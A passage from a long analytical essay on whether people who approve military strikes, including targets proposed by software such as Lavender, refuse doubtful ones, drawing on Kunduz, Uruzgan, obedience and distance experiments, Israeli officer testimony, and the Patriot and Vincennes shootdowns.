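The description of the gate convinced the crew that they had the right place, and one member later wrote that they knew it "with 100% certainty." The hospital had a covered entrance on its north side, and the real objective had no gate there. The aircraft commander gave his consent, and the gunship opened fire at 0208. MSF staff began telephoning at 0219, but the headquarters they reached took almost twenty minutes to understand what the gunship was hitting. The gunship fired 211 rounds in half an hour. The investigation counted at least 30 dead, and MSF (Doctors Without Borders, 2016) later put the number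 at 42.

The crew deferred to the controller because they thought he knew more, much like the nurses who assumed that the doctor had a reason for the dose. Fear of a superior explains little of this, since they questioned him repeatedly and nobody rebuked them. When he mentioned the building "your sensor is on right now", he seemed to be watching their video, but he wasn't. The ground commander, meanwhile, thought the aircraft was looking at his objective, and each side took the other's confidence as evidence that they had the right building.

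The form of the questions made this worse. The investigators criticised the navigator for leading communication. In his final check, for example, he asked the controller to confirm that the target was the T-shaped building. If he had asked what shape the building was, the controller would at least have had to produce the answer himself. Reading out the compound's on-screen coordinates would have been better still, since any headquarters with the no-strike list could have recognised them. The crew did send those coordinates to a headquarters less than a minute before firing, but nobody there acknowledged them.

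The crew had the time, authority and information that a real veto requires. They had watched the target and the convoy for 68 minutes, had recently refuelled and could see for themselves that the convoy was in no danger. The aircraft commander could withhold his consent, and the investigation found that he had a duty to clarify orders that clearly suggested an unauthorised attack. But the crew did not use the decisive piece of information they had.

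The investigators concluded that both the ground commander and the aircrew had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict. Red River Radio's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime* (2016) reported that the Pentagon nevertheless held that the strike was not a war crime, as MSF believed it was, and blamed "human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures".

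### The approver alone at a desk

If the risk of dying in a crash did not reliably make first officers challenge their captains, a possible reprimand for approving a bad target is unlikely to make an approver refuse. The approver may even have more reason to approve, because refusing can soon damage a career, while the harm from approving falls on somebody else and may never be discovered. A captain who abandons a landing because the first officer objected also loses only a few minutes and some fuel, whereas a commander who gives up a strike may be leaving his own soldiers in danger, or believe he is, as the ground commander at Kunduz said he did.

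In one respect, an approver can refuse more easily than a first officer, who has to act to stop a bad landing and, as a last resort, take the controls from the captain. An approver who doubts a nomination can simply wait, unless the commander can pass it to someone else.

People who work alone lack the peer support that did most to reduce obedience in the experiments. Milgram's volunteers refused when others refused, and JoVE credits the chance to talk to colleagues with reducing obedience in Rank and Jacobson's study. A second opinion from a nearby colleague costs very little compared with the rest of a targeting system. It is less useful if the colleague sees only the same score, and even less useful where staff cuts have ended analysts' direct access to the commander.

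The two-challenge rule could be adapted to this work. An approver would state the doubt, state it again if the answer added no new evidence, and then send the nomination to a reviewer outside that chain of command, with the strike on hold in the meantime. Emergencies would need an exception, and commanders would be tempted to call every strike an emergency. The Kunduz file would have been evidence against an emergency, since the crew had an hour.

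This remedy suits mistakes, because a captain and first officer both want to land safely, and a surgeon generally wants to know that the patient is about to bleed. A commander who has deliberately ordered the arrest of everyone who organised a strike has no use for an approver who thinks the order is wrong, and learns from a second challenge only whom to replace. Milgram's experiment is closer to that situation than the cockpit records are, because the experimenter meant what he ordered, and the volunteers who stopped had no error to report to him. They also had less to lose than a commander's subordinate, since they had no career in his laboratory and could leave with the $4.50 he had already paid them.

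## Experiments and surveys on distance from the person targeted

In Milgram's experiments, volunteers disobeyed more often the nearer they were to the victim. An approver may be on a different continent from everyone on the target list. Besides physical distance, it matters how much the approver can see, how many other people act between the decision and the death, and whether the approver judges a person or a record of one.

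| | Physical distance | Visual detail | Steps between decision and death | What they judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a bayonet | About a metre | Everything | None | A person |
| Bomber crew over a city in 1943 | Several kilometres | Streets and fires | None | An aiming point |
| Drone crew | Often thousands of kilometres | Live video, sometimes for days | None, or a call to another aircraft | A person seen from above |
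| Approver of a machine-made list | Anywhere from nearby to another continent | A still picture, or nothing | Several people | A record |

In a passage quoted in *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care*, the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman wrote that harming someone we touch is difficult, while it is "quite easy to be cruel towards a person we neither see nor hear." If distance is measured by the senses in this way, a drone crew watching its target on video is closer to it than an artillery crew ten kilometres away.

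### Grossman's claim

The best-known claim about distance comes from Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who taught psychology at West Point. In *On Killing* (1995), he argued that most people strongly resist killing someone at close range and that this resistance weakens with distance. He put bomber and artillery crews at the far end of his scale and wrote that he had found nobody at that distance who refused to kill.

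Part of his evidence for the resistance came from S.L.A. Marshall, an army historian who claimed in 1947 that no more than a quarter of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical action of the Second World War. Other historians doubt that Marshall ever counted. In 1988 Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving notebooks contained no such figures, and that an officer who had accompanied him could not recall him asking soldiers whether they had fired. Robert Engen later read questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled in during the war and found no sign of a widespread failure to shoot. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, since a soldier may hold his fire because he is frightened or can't see a target.

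These doubts weaken the claim that soldiers are reluctant to kill at close range, but they leave open whether distance makes killing easier. Grossman relied heavily on soldiers' recollections to argue that it does. Bomber crews also differ from riflemen in more than distance, since they work as a team, can't walk away and attack places more than people.

### Killing ladybugs by video link

Abraham Rutchick, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, isolated the effect of distance by asking 317 students to kill ladybugs. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* describes the experiment, which his team published in 2017. Each student got ten ladybugs and a machine that appeared to grind them up, and had to kill at least two. Some sat two feet from the machine, and the rest operated it from another room over a video link. The machine was fake, so no ladybugs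 died.

The students in another room killed more. It made little difference whether they believed the machine was in California or in Virginia, according to CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017). The effect seems to have come from working through a screen rather than from how far away the machine was.

Rutchick's group then repeated the experiment and reported the results in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* (Katz, McManus and colleagues, 2026). Among the 205 students analysed, those beside the machine killed an average of 6.4 ladybugs out of ten, and those in another room killed 7.0. The gap was smaller than the team had expected. It was 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), and they had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.40. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.46, which is compatible with no effect and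 with a moderate one. If the true effect is 0.18, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in four, and a reliable test would need nearly a thousand students.

Distance had a clearer effect on feelings. The remote students reported less negative emotion about the killing (*d* = 0.42). In 2017 the team had found a significant difference in killing but not in emotion, although both differences pointed the same way in both studies. Katz and colleagues suggest that feeling distant dulls people's emotions, which leads them to kill more. But the students rated their feelings only afterwards, and a student who had just killed eight ladybugs may have talked himself into not minding.

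The instruction to kill at least two also limits what these experiments can show about refusal. Four of the 219 students recruited for the later study withdrew before the killing started. Everyone else had agreed to kill something, so the researchers were measuring how many a willing person would kill.

### Changing the view and the description

In *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement*, Petras, ten Oever and Jansma (2016) had fifteen volunteers play a game in which they shot soldiers and spared civilians, sometimes from about two metres away and sometimes from above. Brain recordings suggested that the volunteers were less aroused when they looked down from above. They reacted about as fast from either view and made errors in fewer than 4 percent of trials. The task may have been too easy for distance to cause mistakes.

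Other experiments changed how the target or partner appeared. Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions*, found that people behaved more selfishly towards partners whose faces a filter had blurred. In experiments reported in a University of Alberta thesis, *The Role of Target “Humanness” on Killing*, people killed more insects, and felt less guilt, when the insects seemed less human. These findings bear directly on targeting software, because whoever designs the approver's screen chooses how it describes the person targeted.

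In five studies, Danielson et al. (2024) found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. If approvers think the same way, they would worry less about harming people in a targeted house whom the file does not identify.

Milgram's results remain the most striking evidence on how the number of steps between a person and the harm affects obedience, since nearly every volunteer went along when somebody else gave the shocks. People also blame others less for indirect harm. In 2009 Neeru Paharia and colleagues found that people judged a drug company less harshly when it sold a drug to another firm that then raised the price steeply than when it raised the price itself. The effect weakened when people compared the two cases side by side. The experiment measured blame but did not test what people would do themselves.

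### What drone crews report

A drone crew in Nevada may watch one man for days before killing him, although Grossman's scale would place them next to bomber crews. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel*, a research review, suggests that the closeness that develops from this watching may explain some of the stress that drone crews report. Brandon Bryant, a former sensor operator, told GQ in 2013 that he had watched on an infrared screen as a man he had helped to kill bled to death, his body cooling to the colour of the ground.

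Surveys and medical records don't suggest that such experiences leave crews with unusually high rates of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

| Drone crews | Measure | Rate | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,084 in the US Air Force | Symptoms reported in an anonymous survey | 4.3% | 10–18% of troops returning from deployment |
| US Air Force crews, medical records | Diagnosis and treatment | Under 1% | Mental health problems about as common as among pilots of manned aircraft |
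| 2,856 in the US Army, 2012–2014 | Diagnosis in medical records | 3.26% | 6.87% of other enlisted soldiers |

The Air Force figures come from *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014). The 4.3 percent rate of symptoms is a little above the roughly 3.5 percent of American adults who have PTSD in a given year. However, only 49 percent of the crews responded, and 27 percent of those under special operations command, who may well have seen the most strikes. The gap between the survey and the medical records could mean that crews hide symptoms from doctors who might ground them.

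The Army figures come from Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*. After they adjusted for age, combat experience and other differences, drone operators had a 34 percent lower risk of a PTSD diagnosis. Operators were also less likely to be screened, and many had never been in combat. The comparison doesn't separate operators who took part in killing from those who only watched.

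*The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that average depression and anxiety scores among 41 Israeli operators were below the diagnostic cut-offs. Burnout appears more common than PTSD. An earlier survey of 296 American crew members, cited by Chappelle and colleagues, found high exhaustion in 14 to 26 percent.

Moral injury may be more relevant to measure than PTSD. It is the lasting distress that follows from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. An operator can be ashamed of a strike for years without having the symptoms on a PTSD checklist. Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, argue that crews who launch strikes feel more guilt than those who only watch. That is plausible, but their review gives a PTSD rate of 8.2 percent for Nelson's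 study, which reported 3.26 percent, so its comparisons need checking.

The US defence budget law for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to study the mental health of drone crews, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). DefenseScoop reports that the study would cover conditions including burnout and moral injury, and Task & Purpose reports that it would include people who work in targeting. If the Pentagon publishes separate results for targeting staff, researchers could compare people who watch a target with people who handle only the paperwork.

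None of these surveys measured refusal. People who see the target may find a strike harder to live with and still carry it out.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

Before dawn, a Predator drone was following two SUVs and a pickup truck in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. The vehicles were three and a half miles from a dozen American special operations soldiers, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. The drone's crew sat at an air base in the United States, where other analysts watched the same video. A controller with the soldiers passed the crew's reports to the ground commander. The commander was a few miles from the convoy but had to rely on reports about it from people on the other side of the world.

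An AC-130 gunship was also overhead. At 0531, its commander warned that he could stay about five more minutes unless he got an order to fire, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, which reconstructs the morning from the investigation's interviews. The ground commander was able to refuse, and at that point he chose to wait because he judged the convoy still too far away.

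A transcript of the drone crew's conversation, made public in 2011, shows how the doubt about children faded. When an analyst reported at least one child near a vehicle, crew members disputed it, and one complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The description later changed from "children" to "adolescents", and the controller remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

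According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that two children had been spotted. He also found that the crew led the commander to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. McHale wrote that any sign the convoy was not an attacking force "was ignored or downplayed by the Predator crew," the Press Herald reported. He also blamed command posts for failing to give the commander evidence that the vehicles were no threat. Intercepted messages about insurgents massing nearby seemed to confirm what the crew had told the commander.

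The commander approved the strike, and helicopters fired on the vehicles. The helicopter crews stopped after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women were present. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). McHale also criticised commanders for failing to report clear evidence of civilian casualties for nearly 12 hours.

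The gunship's commander was flying over the same valley and seems to have been just as keen to fire as the distant drone crew, so distance alone may not explain the crew's eagerness. He told McHale that he knew the soldiers would be in greater danger once he left. The drone crew may have shared his concern for them. People who talk to soldiers on the radio for hours can feel close to them while seeing the people in the trucks only as shapes on a screen.

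The drone crew also had hours of live video, but the images were too unclear to change its members' expectation of seeing insurgents. The helicopter crews finally stopped attacking when they noticed the colours of women's clothing. If someone had recognised that clothing an hour earlier and told the commander, he would have had a strong reason to keep waiting.

### An approver without the view

The commander in Uruzgan resembles an approver of machine-made nominations more than the drone crew does, because he received a summary from which others had removed most of the doubt. An approver may receive a name and a score, and possibly nobody has watched the person named.

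Still, a record can contain facts that a camera can't show. A date of birth would have settled the argument about the children better than the Predator's video did, so a good file may be more useful than a live view for catching mistakes. A file may be less useful for deciding whether to refuse a policy, because it may be accurate. An approver who has watched a man walk his daughter to school may want to spare him even though the software identified him correctly.

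The evidence that an approver's distance makes refusal less likely is indirect. Experiments on killing through a screen used insects, and the effect was small and uncertain. Experiments with blurred faces measured selfishness, and Milgram tested the effect of having someone else give the shocks. None of these experiments asked people to approve names on a list. Some Israeli officers have said that a machine made killing easier for them, but we can't tell from their remarks how much of this was due to the machine and how much to not seeing the target.

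An army could test whether seeing the person targeted affects refusals, using its own officers and closed cases. Half the officers would review the usual file, and half would review the same file with ten minutes of video of the person. Researchers would need to count refusals of sound and unsound nominations separately, since video might make officers refuse more of both.

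## Testimony from Israeli intelligence officers about seconds-long reviews

The best-known accounts of people approving targets proposed by machines in a war come from Israeli intelligence officers. Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Several officers later told reporters anonymously how they had worked with two systems, the Gospel, which proposes buildings and other sites to strike, and Lavender, which scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

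### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has publicized its use of the Gospel, which its spokesperson said on 2 November 2023 "enables the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". *A mass assassination factory*, an investigation published that month by +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call, quotes the statement. It also cites interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, who said that the Gospel also recommends striking the private homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The army claims that the system helps reduce civilian casualties, but critics called it unproven at best, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

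Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza. During the 2021 war, he said, a new targeting division that used AI produced 100 in a day. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war the army struck 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. Intelligence officers who had served in the 2014 and 2021 wars told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value within weeks.

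The people who compiled the targets had incentives that worked against refusing doubtful ones. One of them said that they worked through a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target and felt that their superiors judged them by how many they produced. By itself, a surplus of targets should make refusal easier, because a headquarters with more targets than aircraft can drop a doubtful one and still have somewhere to send its pilots.

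Lavender became public in April 2024 through *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an article for +972 and Local Call based on accounts from six intelligence officers. In a later interview, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Yuval Abraham described a machine-learning program that scanned Gaza's entire population of more than two million people and rated how likely each person was to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. The army treated anyone above a threshold as a member, and as many as 37,000 people were listed. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a targeted man had gone home, so that the air force could bomb him there.

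Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that the Israeli military was using in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### Twenty seconds a name

The officers said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring anyone to check why the software had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he normally spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the target was male. The army knew that the software was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. Abraham reported that the army had given its approval after staff checked a few hundred of the names by hand and found this error rate.

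A check of that kind tells a commander that roughly 3,700 of the 37,000 names are wrong, but not which ones.

Checking that the target is male finds very few of the wrong names. The army assumed that fighters were men, so a woman on the list was an obvious error, perhaps because she was using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the wrong names belonged to a woman. The check would remove 370 people and pass the other 3,330, including any man who merely shared a fighter's name. The approvals were therefore not strictly a rubber stamp, because finding a woman would have stopped them, but nothing in a man's file would have changed the decision.

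The 10 percent error rate also depends on what the army counted as a correct identification. Abraham said in the interview that some of the people the army targeted belonged to Hamas's civilian apparatus. If the staff who checked the sample counted municipal clerks as correct identifications, more than one in ten people on the list were not fighters.

### The army's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) told the Guardian, which had shared in the story, that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the reported system as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives the army could attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the army's own further restrictions.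 UPI (2024) reported that on 7 April a spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the use of Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

Some of this disagreement is about labels. Officers could use the term "targeting system" for a tool that combines many sources and rates people, while the army calls the same tool a database. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether it makes predictions, because a rating of how likely somebody is to be a fighter is a prediction.

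The army's point about analysts does not refute the officers' testimony, because it concerns what the directives require, and the officers were describing what the army allowed in the first weeks of the war. Both could be accurate if the sweeping approval suspended a directive or if people ignored it. The army did not tell the Guardian which instructions were in force that autumn.

Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the accounts at least partly compatible. In both, software takes a first look and people act on the result, so it matters whether anybody analyses a name before it reaches the team that plans the strike. The article cites Mimran and Dahan's claim that a fuller review follows in a "target room". If so, the 20 seconds was only an initial check, and its speed does no harm as long as the later review is careful.

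The officers' account strongly suggests that the 20-second check was the final approval, since the man who described it said he was authorising a bombing. Abraham said that for many months the only supervision of Lavender's choices was checking the target's sex, apart from an estimate of how many civilians would die. Still, six officers can't have seen how every target was approved, and the army may have sent senior commanders through a target room and junior suspects straight to the air force.

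### What the Washington Post found

A December 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin, which drew on accounts from more than a dozen people, reported much longer review times and gave more detail about the rules.

| | Abraham, April 2024 | IDF reply | Washington Post, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks | Six unnamed intelligence officers | The army's spokespeople | More than a dozen people |
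| Time per target | About 20 seconds, according to one officer | No figure | Three minutes to five hours |
| Corroboration | No duty to examine the raw intelligence | Independent examination of each target | Two human-derived sources, later cut to one |
| Least demanding check | Is the target male? | Legal definitions and further restrictions | At times, only whether the target was male |

Kahn and colleagues, who ran the West Point experiment, cite the Post in a footnote. They call the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect", and write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that Israeli commanders accepted in their rules of engagement. They also say that the Israeli controversy is beyond the scope of their paper.

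The Post's times give the first of these claims some support. Even the shortest, three minutes, is nine times as long as 20 seconds, so seconds-long reviews were evidently not universal. But the Post also reported that at times the only check was that the target was male, which should take less than three minutes. The range also doesn't show what was typical. If 19 reviews in 20 took three minutes and the other took five hours, the average would be about 18 minutes, although almost every target would have had three. And a range of times gathered from other people can't show that one officer was wrong about how long his own reviews took.

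The claim about commanders is probably right, but it doesn't rebut Abraham. He had reported that the army itself approved the wholesale use of the lists, and a threshold score is a confidence level that somebody in authority has accepted. Kahn and colleagues add the view that the rules are more to blame than the reviewers.

The change in the corroboration rule shows how much a commander can alter without changing the software. "Human-derived" presumably means evidence that came from people and not from the algorithm's score. If sources are independent, and each supports the nomination of a real member seven times in ten and of a non-member twice in ten, the rules would give the following results for the list of 37,000 with its 3,700 mistakes.

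| Sources required | Real members approved | Others approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 16,317 | 148 | 0.9% |
| One | 23,310 | 740 | 3.1% |
| None | 33,300 | 3,700 | 10% |

The error rates for the sources are invented, but most plausible rates would give the same pattern. Going from two sources to one increases approvals by nearly half and wrong approvals fivefold. If a commander drops the last source too, the error rate returns to that of the software alone, no matter how many people sign.

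Relaxing a rule that requires a second source is much easier to justify for a rocket crew than for a junior member asleep at home. An army that has just suffered a massacre may have few informants, and the crew could fire again while the army looks for a second source. But sources told +972 Magazine that in most cases nobody was conducting military activity from the homes the army bombed, so an analyst could often have taken another day to look.

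### Haste as correct procedure

A reviewer who skims a file he is supposed to read is breaking a rule, and his supervisor can notice that he is faster than everyone else and reassign him. But if the rule only requires him to confirm that the target is male, a 20-second review follows it, and an officer who spends an hour on each name has to justify the time.

Most of the testimony suggests that the problem was the rules. One source told +972 Magazine that after 7 October a senior intelligence officer set the goal of killing as many Hamas operatives as possible, and that the army relaxed its criteria for harming civilians. The same source said that the army sometimes bombed an area based on a mobile phone's approximate location, to save the work of locating the person more exactly.

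The limit on civilian deaths is the clearest example of a rule replacing a decision. Five sources said that each target file gives the number of civilians likely to die. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that commanders sometimes refused to approve strikes on a house marked "Collateral Damage 5", meaning five expected civilian deaths, and approved them only if a senior Hamas commander was known to live there. Another source said that in the war that began in 2023, a general directive of "Collateral Damage 5" authorised every strike expected to kill five civilians or fewer. Abraham later put the limit for a suspected junior militant at up to 20.

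Under a directive of that kind, the approver compares two numbers. Because the file is in order, refusing to approve a strike on a house where four civilians are likely to die would mean objecting to the directive itself, and a captain at a desk is poorly placed to do that. The IDF denies that it worked this way, saying that its procedures require an individual assessment of each target and that commanders did not approve strikes by category. The dispute is about a written order, so a single document could settle it.

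*Data-driven deaths*, published by The National in July 2025, describes a similar use of scores. Daniels, a former British army officer with close Israeli military connections, told the publication that Israeli target officers were content with a probability of 80 percent. The figure might be 95 percent for a low-value target and as low as 60 for a high-value one. He was repeating what others had told him, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but the pattern is believable because commanders generally accept more doubt for more valuable targets. If the scores were accurate, four in ten of the targets approved at 60 percent would be mistakes, and an approver who only compared the score with the minimum would let all of them through.

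Commanders could not easily correct a hasty review, because officers reportedly did not always tell them whether a report came from an algorithm. Personnel changes in Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, may also have left fewer people inclined to object.

The officers' doubts did not necessarily lead them to refuse. Abraham said that many of the people he interviewed from intelligence and the air force opposed the Netanyahu government and felt uneasy about what they were doing. He said they needed to hear that a strike had some military objective, and that how convincing the objective was mattered less. A list of names with a score for each one provides such an objective for every strike.

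### What the witnesses can and cannot show

Fortune (2024) noted in its summary of the Lavender story that the sources were unnamed and that it could not verify their account. The officers probably would not have spoken without anonymity, because serving officers who disclose targeting methods risk prison. But because they are unnamed, readers can't tell whether some of Abraham's six officers were also among the Post's dozen. If they were, the two investigations corroborate each other less than they seem to.

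Abraham told an interviewer that some of his sources feel guilty about what they saw, while others see nothing wrong with their work and are happy to talk about it. An admission of carelessness is more credible from the second group, because they don't see it as an admission. But his reporting may leave out officers who spent an hour on every file. They have no misconduct to report, and Abraham said that his investigations focus on exposing war crimes and that he chooses what goes into them. He also said that he wants at least three sources, and often four or five, for a serious claim that rests on testimony alone.

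That standard works well for an order, which many people receive. It can't work for the 20 seconds, because only the officer can say how long he looked, and people are bad at estimating how long they spend on routine tasks. He might have taken ten seconds or a minute. The check for sex is better supported because both investigations reported it. It also matters more, because a longer review would be no better if the officer only confirmed that the person was male.

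Witnesses can establish how officers understood the rules and that some reviews were cursory, but not the average review time, how it changed from month to month, or what share of target nominations officers refused.

The disclosures of 2025 don't fill these gaps. +972 reported on an internal Israeli intelligence database whose figures imply that 83 percent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That is a grave finding, but it doesn't measure the quality of the vetting. If Lavender correctly identifies a fighter and a bomb kills him and five of his neighbours, 83 percent of the dead are civilians. As of October 2026, no official inquiry appears to have published review times or the text of the orders.

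RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to them. If the software keeps ordinary logs, they would show when an officer opened a file, which documents he viewed and when he approved or rejected the nomination. An inspector could use them to calculate the median review time for junior suspects in, say, November 2023, and the share of those nominations that reviewers rejected. The army could release both figures without exposing an informant. The logs would not show whether an officer was reading a file while it was open, or whether he had a useful conversation about it with an analyst.

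The orders would be more informative than the timestamps. The order that cut the required sources from two to one has a date and presumably a signature, as does any instruction that officers need only check that a target was male. If commanders gave that instruction, officers who approved targets in 20 seconds were doing what they were told.

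## Investigations of air-defence and missile-warning decisions

The Israeli army has not released the logs that would show how its officers reviewed each name. Investigators of air-defence disasters have had better evidence. After the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, analysts used the ship's data tapes to work out which buttons the operators had pressed and what their consoles had shown. Unlike someone approving a strike on a warehouse, air-defence crews also act under the pressure of thinking they are about to be killed.

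### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The Patriot is an American missile battery whose software classifies the objects its radar tracks. On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They checked it with identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which friendly aircraft automatically answer a coded signal, and got no reply. They fired and killed the two-man crew of a British Tornado descending towards its base.

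The British board of inquiry traced the mistake to decisions made well before that night (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004). The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were so broad that a Tornado starting its descent met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had little idea what else was in the sky.

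The crew had about a minute to decide. According to the board, waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the software would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. The crew could have refused simply by delaying, but the Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and to recognise generic threats instead of false alarms.

In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army researcher Hawley (2007) puts the decision time at under ten seconds, but mentions the figure only in passing while discussing ballistic missiles. The British board's figure of a minute is safer because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and the witness statements.

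US Central Command investigated and blamed the Tornado's IFF for the misidentification. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed the rules themselves among the causes.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk in an F/A-18 (The Register, 2004). This time the software had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. Much less is public about this case.

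Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the war's first 30 days, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary. The two losses were a tiny share of those sorties, but American Patriot units fired on only eleven targets, Hawley reports, and nine were real ballistic missiles. A crew that fired at something labelled a ballistic missile was therefore right nine times out of ten. The Tornado was the only target that an American crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile, and that label was wrong. Trust in the software was fairly well placed for ballistic missiles and badly misplaced for anti-radiation missiles, but the crews' training didn't distinguish between them.

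The Defense Science Board found that the system's operating procedure was "largely automatic", which would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control. But a crew that hesitates over a real missile may die, and none of the nine Iraqi missiles did any damage.

Hawley's history makes it hard to blame the crews. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. After the first Gulf War, the Patriot community came to prize "trusting the system without question". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that the Army admitted in a briefing that year that other skills had declined during twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles. Army investigators concluded that the system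 was too deadly for crews with so little training. When the Army tested improved software and a new command post a few years later, Hawley's team still saw simulated attacks on friendly aircraft far too often.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that fighters also used. About seven minutes later the ship's missiles hit the Airbus and killed all 290 people aboard.

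The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) explains how the ship's crew came to tell their captain, William Rogers, that an F-14 fighter was diving at them. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft accurately. Its tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily inside its air corridor and sending a civilian IFF code.

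An operator picked up a military IFF code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. He had left his equipment aimed at the airfield, so the signal may have come from an aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the label. According to *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), a sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it. The room was dark, the schedule involved two time zones, and the flight was 27 minutes late.

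Rogers did hold back once, when the aircraft came within 20 miles. He had permission to fire and his air-defence adviser urged him to, but he waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. In roughly the last half-minute before Rogers decided, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was losing altitude, and by the end he was shouting. The petty officer's own console would have shown it climbing. The adviser had the same information but passed the report on without checking it. The large screens Rogers was watching could not display altitude in real time. He fired when the aircraft was about nine miles away.

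Rogers had earlier moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him, leaving that officer's usual post to someone with only on-the-job training. The change seemed sensible, but it removed a safeguard, because the officer might have caught the error from the usual post.

The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. He thought Rogers was entitled to treat the aircraft as hostile until somebody proved otherwise. Crist also found that standing guidance told ships to label all aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which meant a captain could shoot unless he had evidence that the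 aircraft was harmless. Crist ordered a correction.

### Did the crew distrust Aegis?

Kahn and colleagues, who tested the West Point cadets, cite the Vincennes shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Others have called the case "under-trust".

According to the official record, Aegis didn't give the crew an identification of the aircraft that they could have rejected. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". Aegis had recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian code, but Iranian military aircraft could send that code too. The readings were accurate, but several of the crew misread them or didn't look at them.

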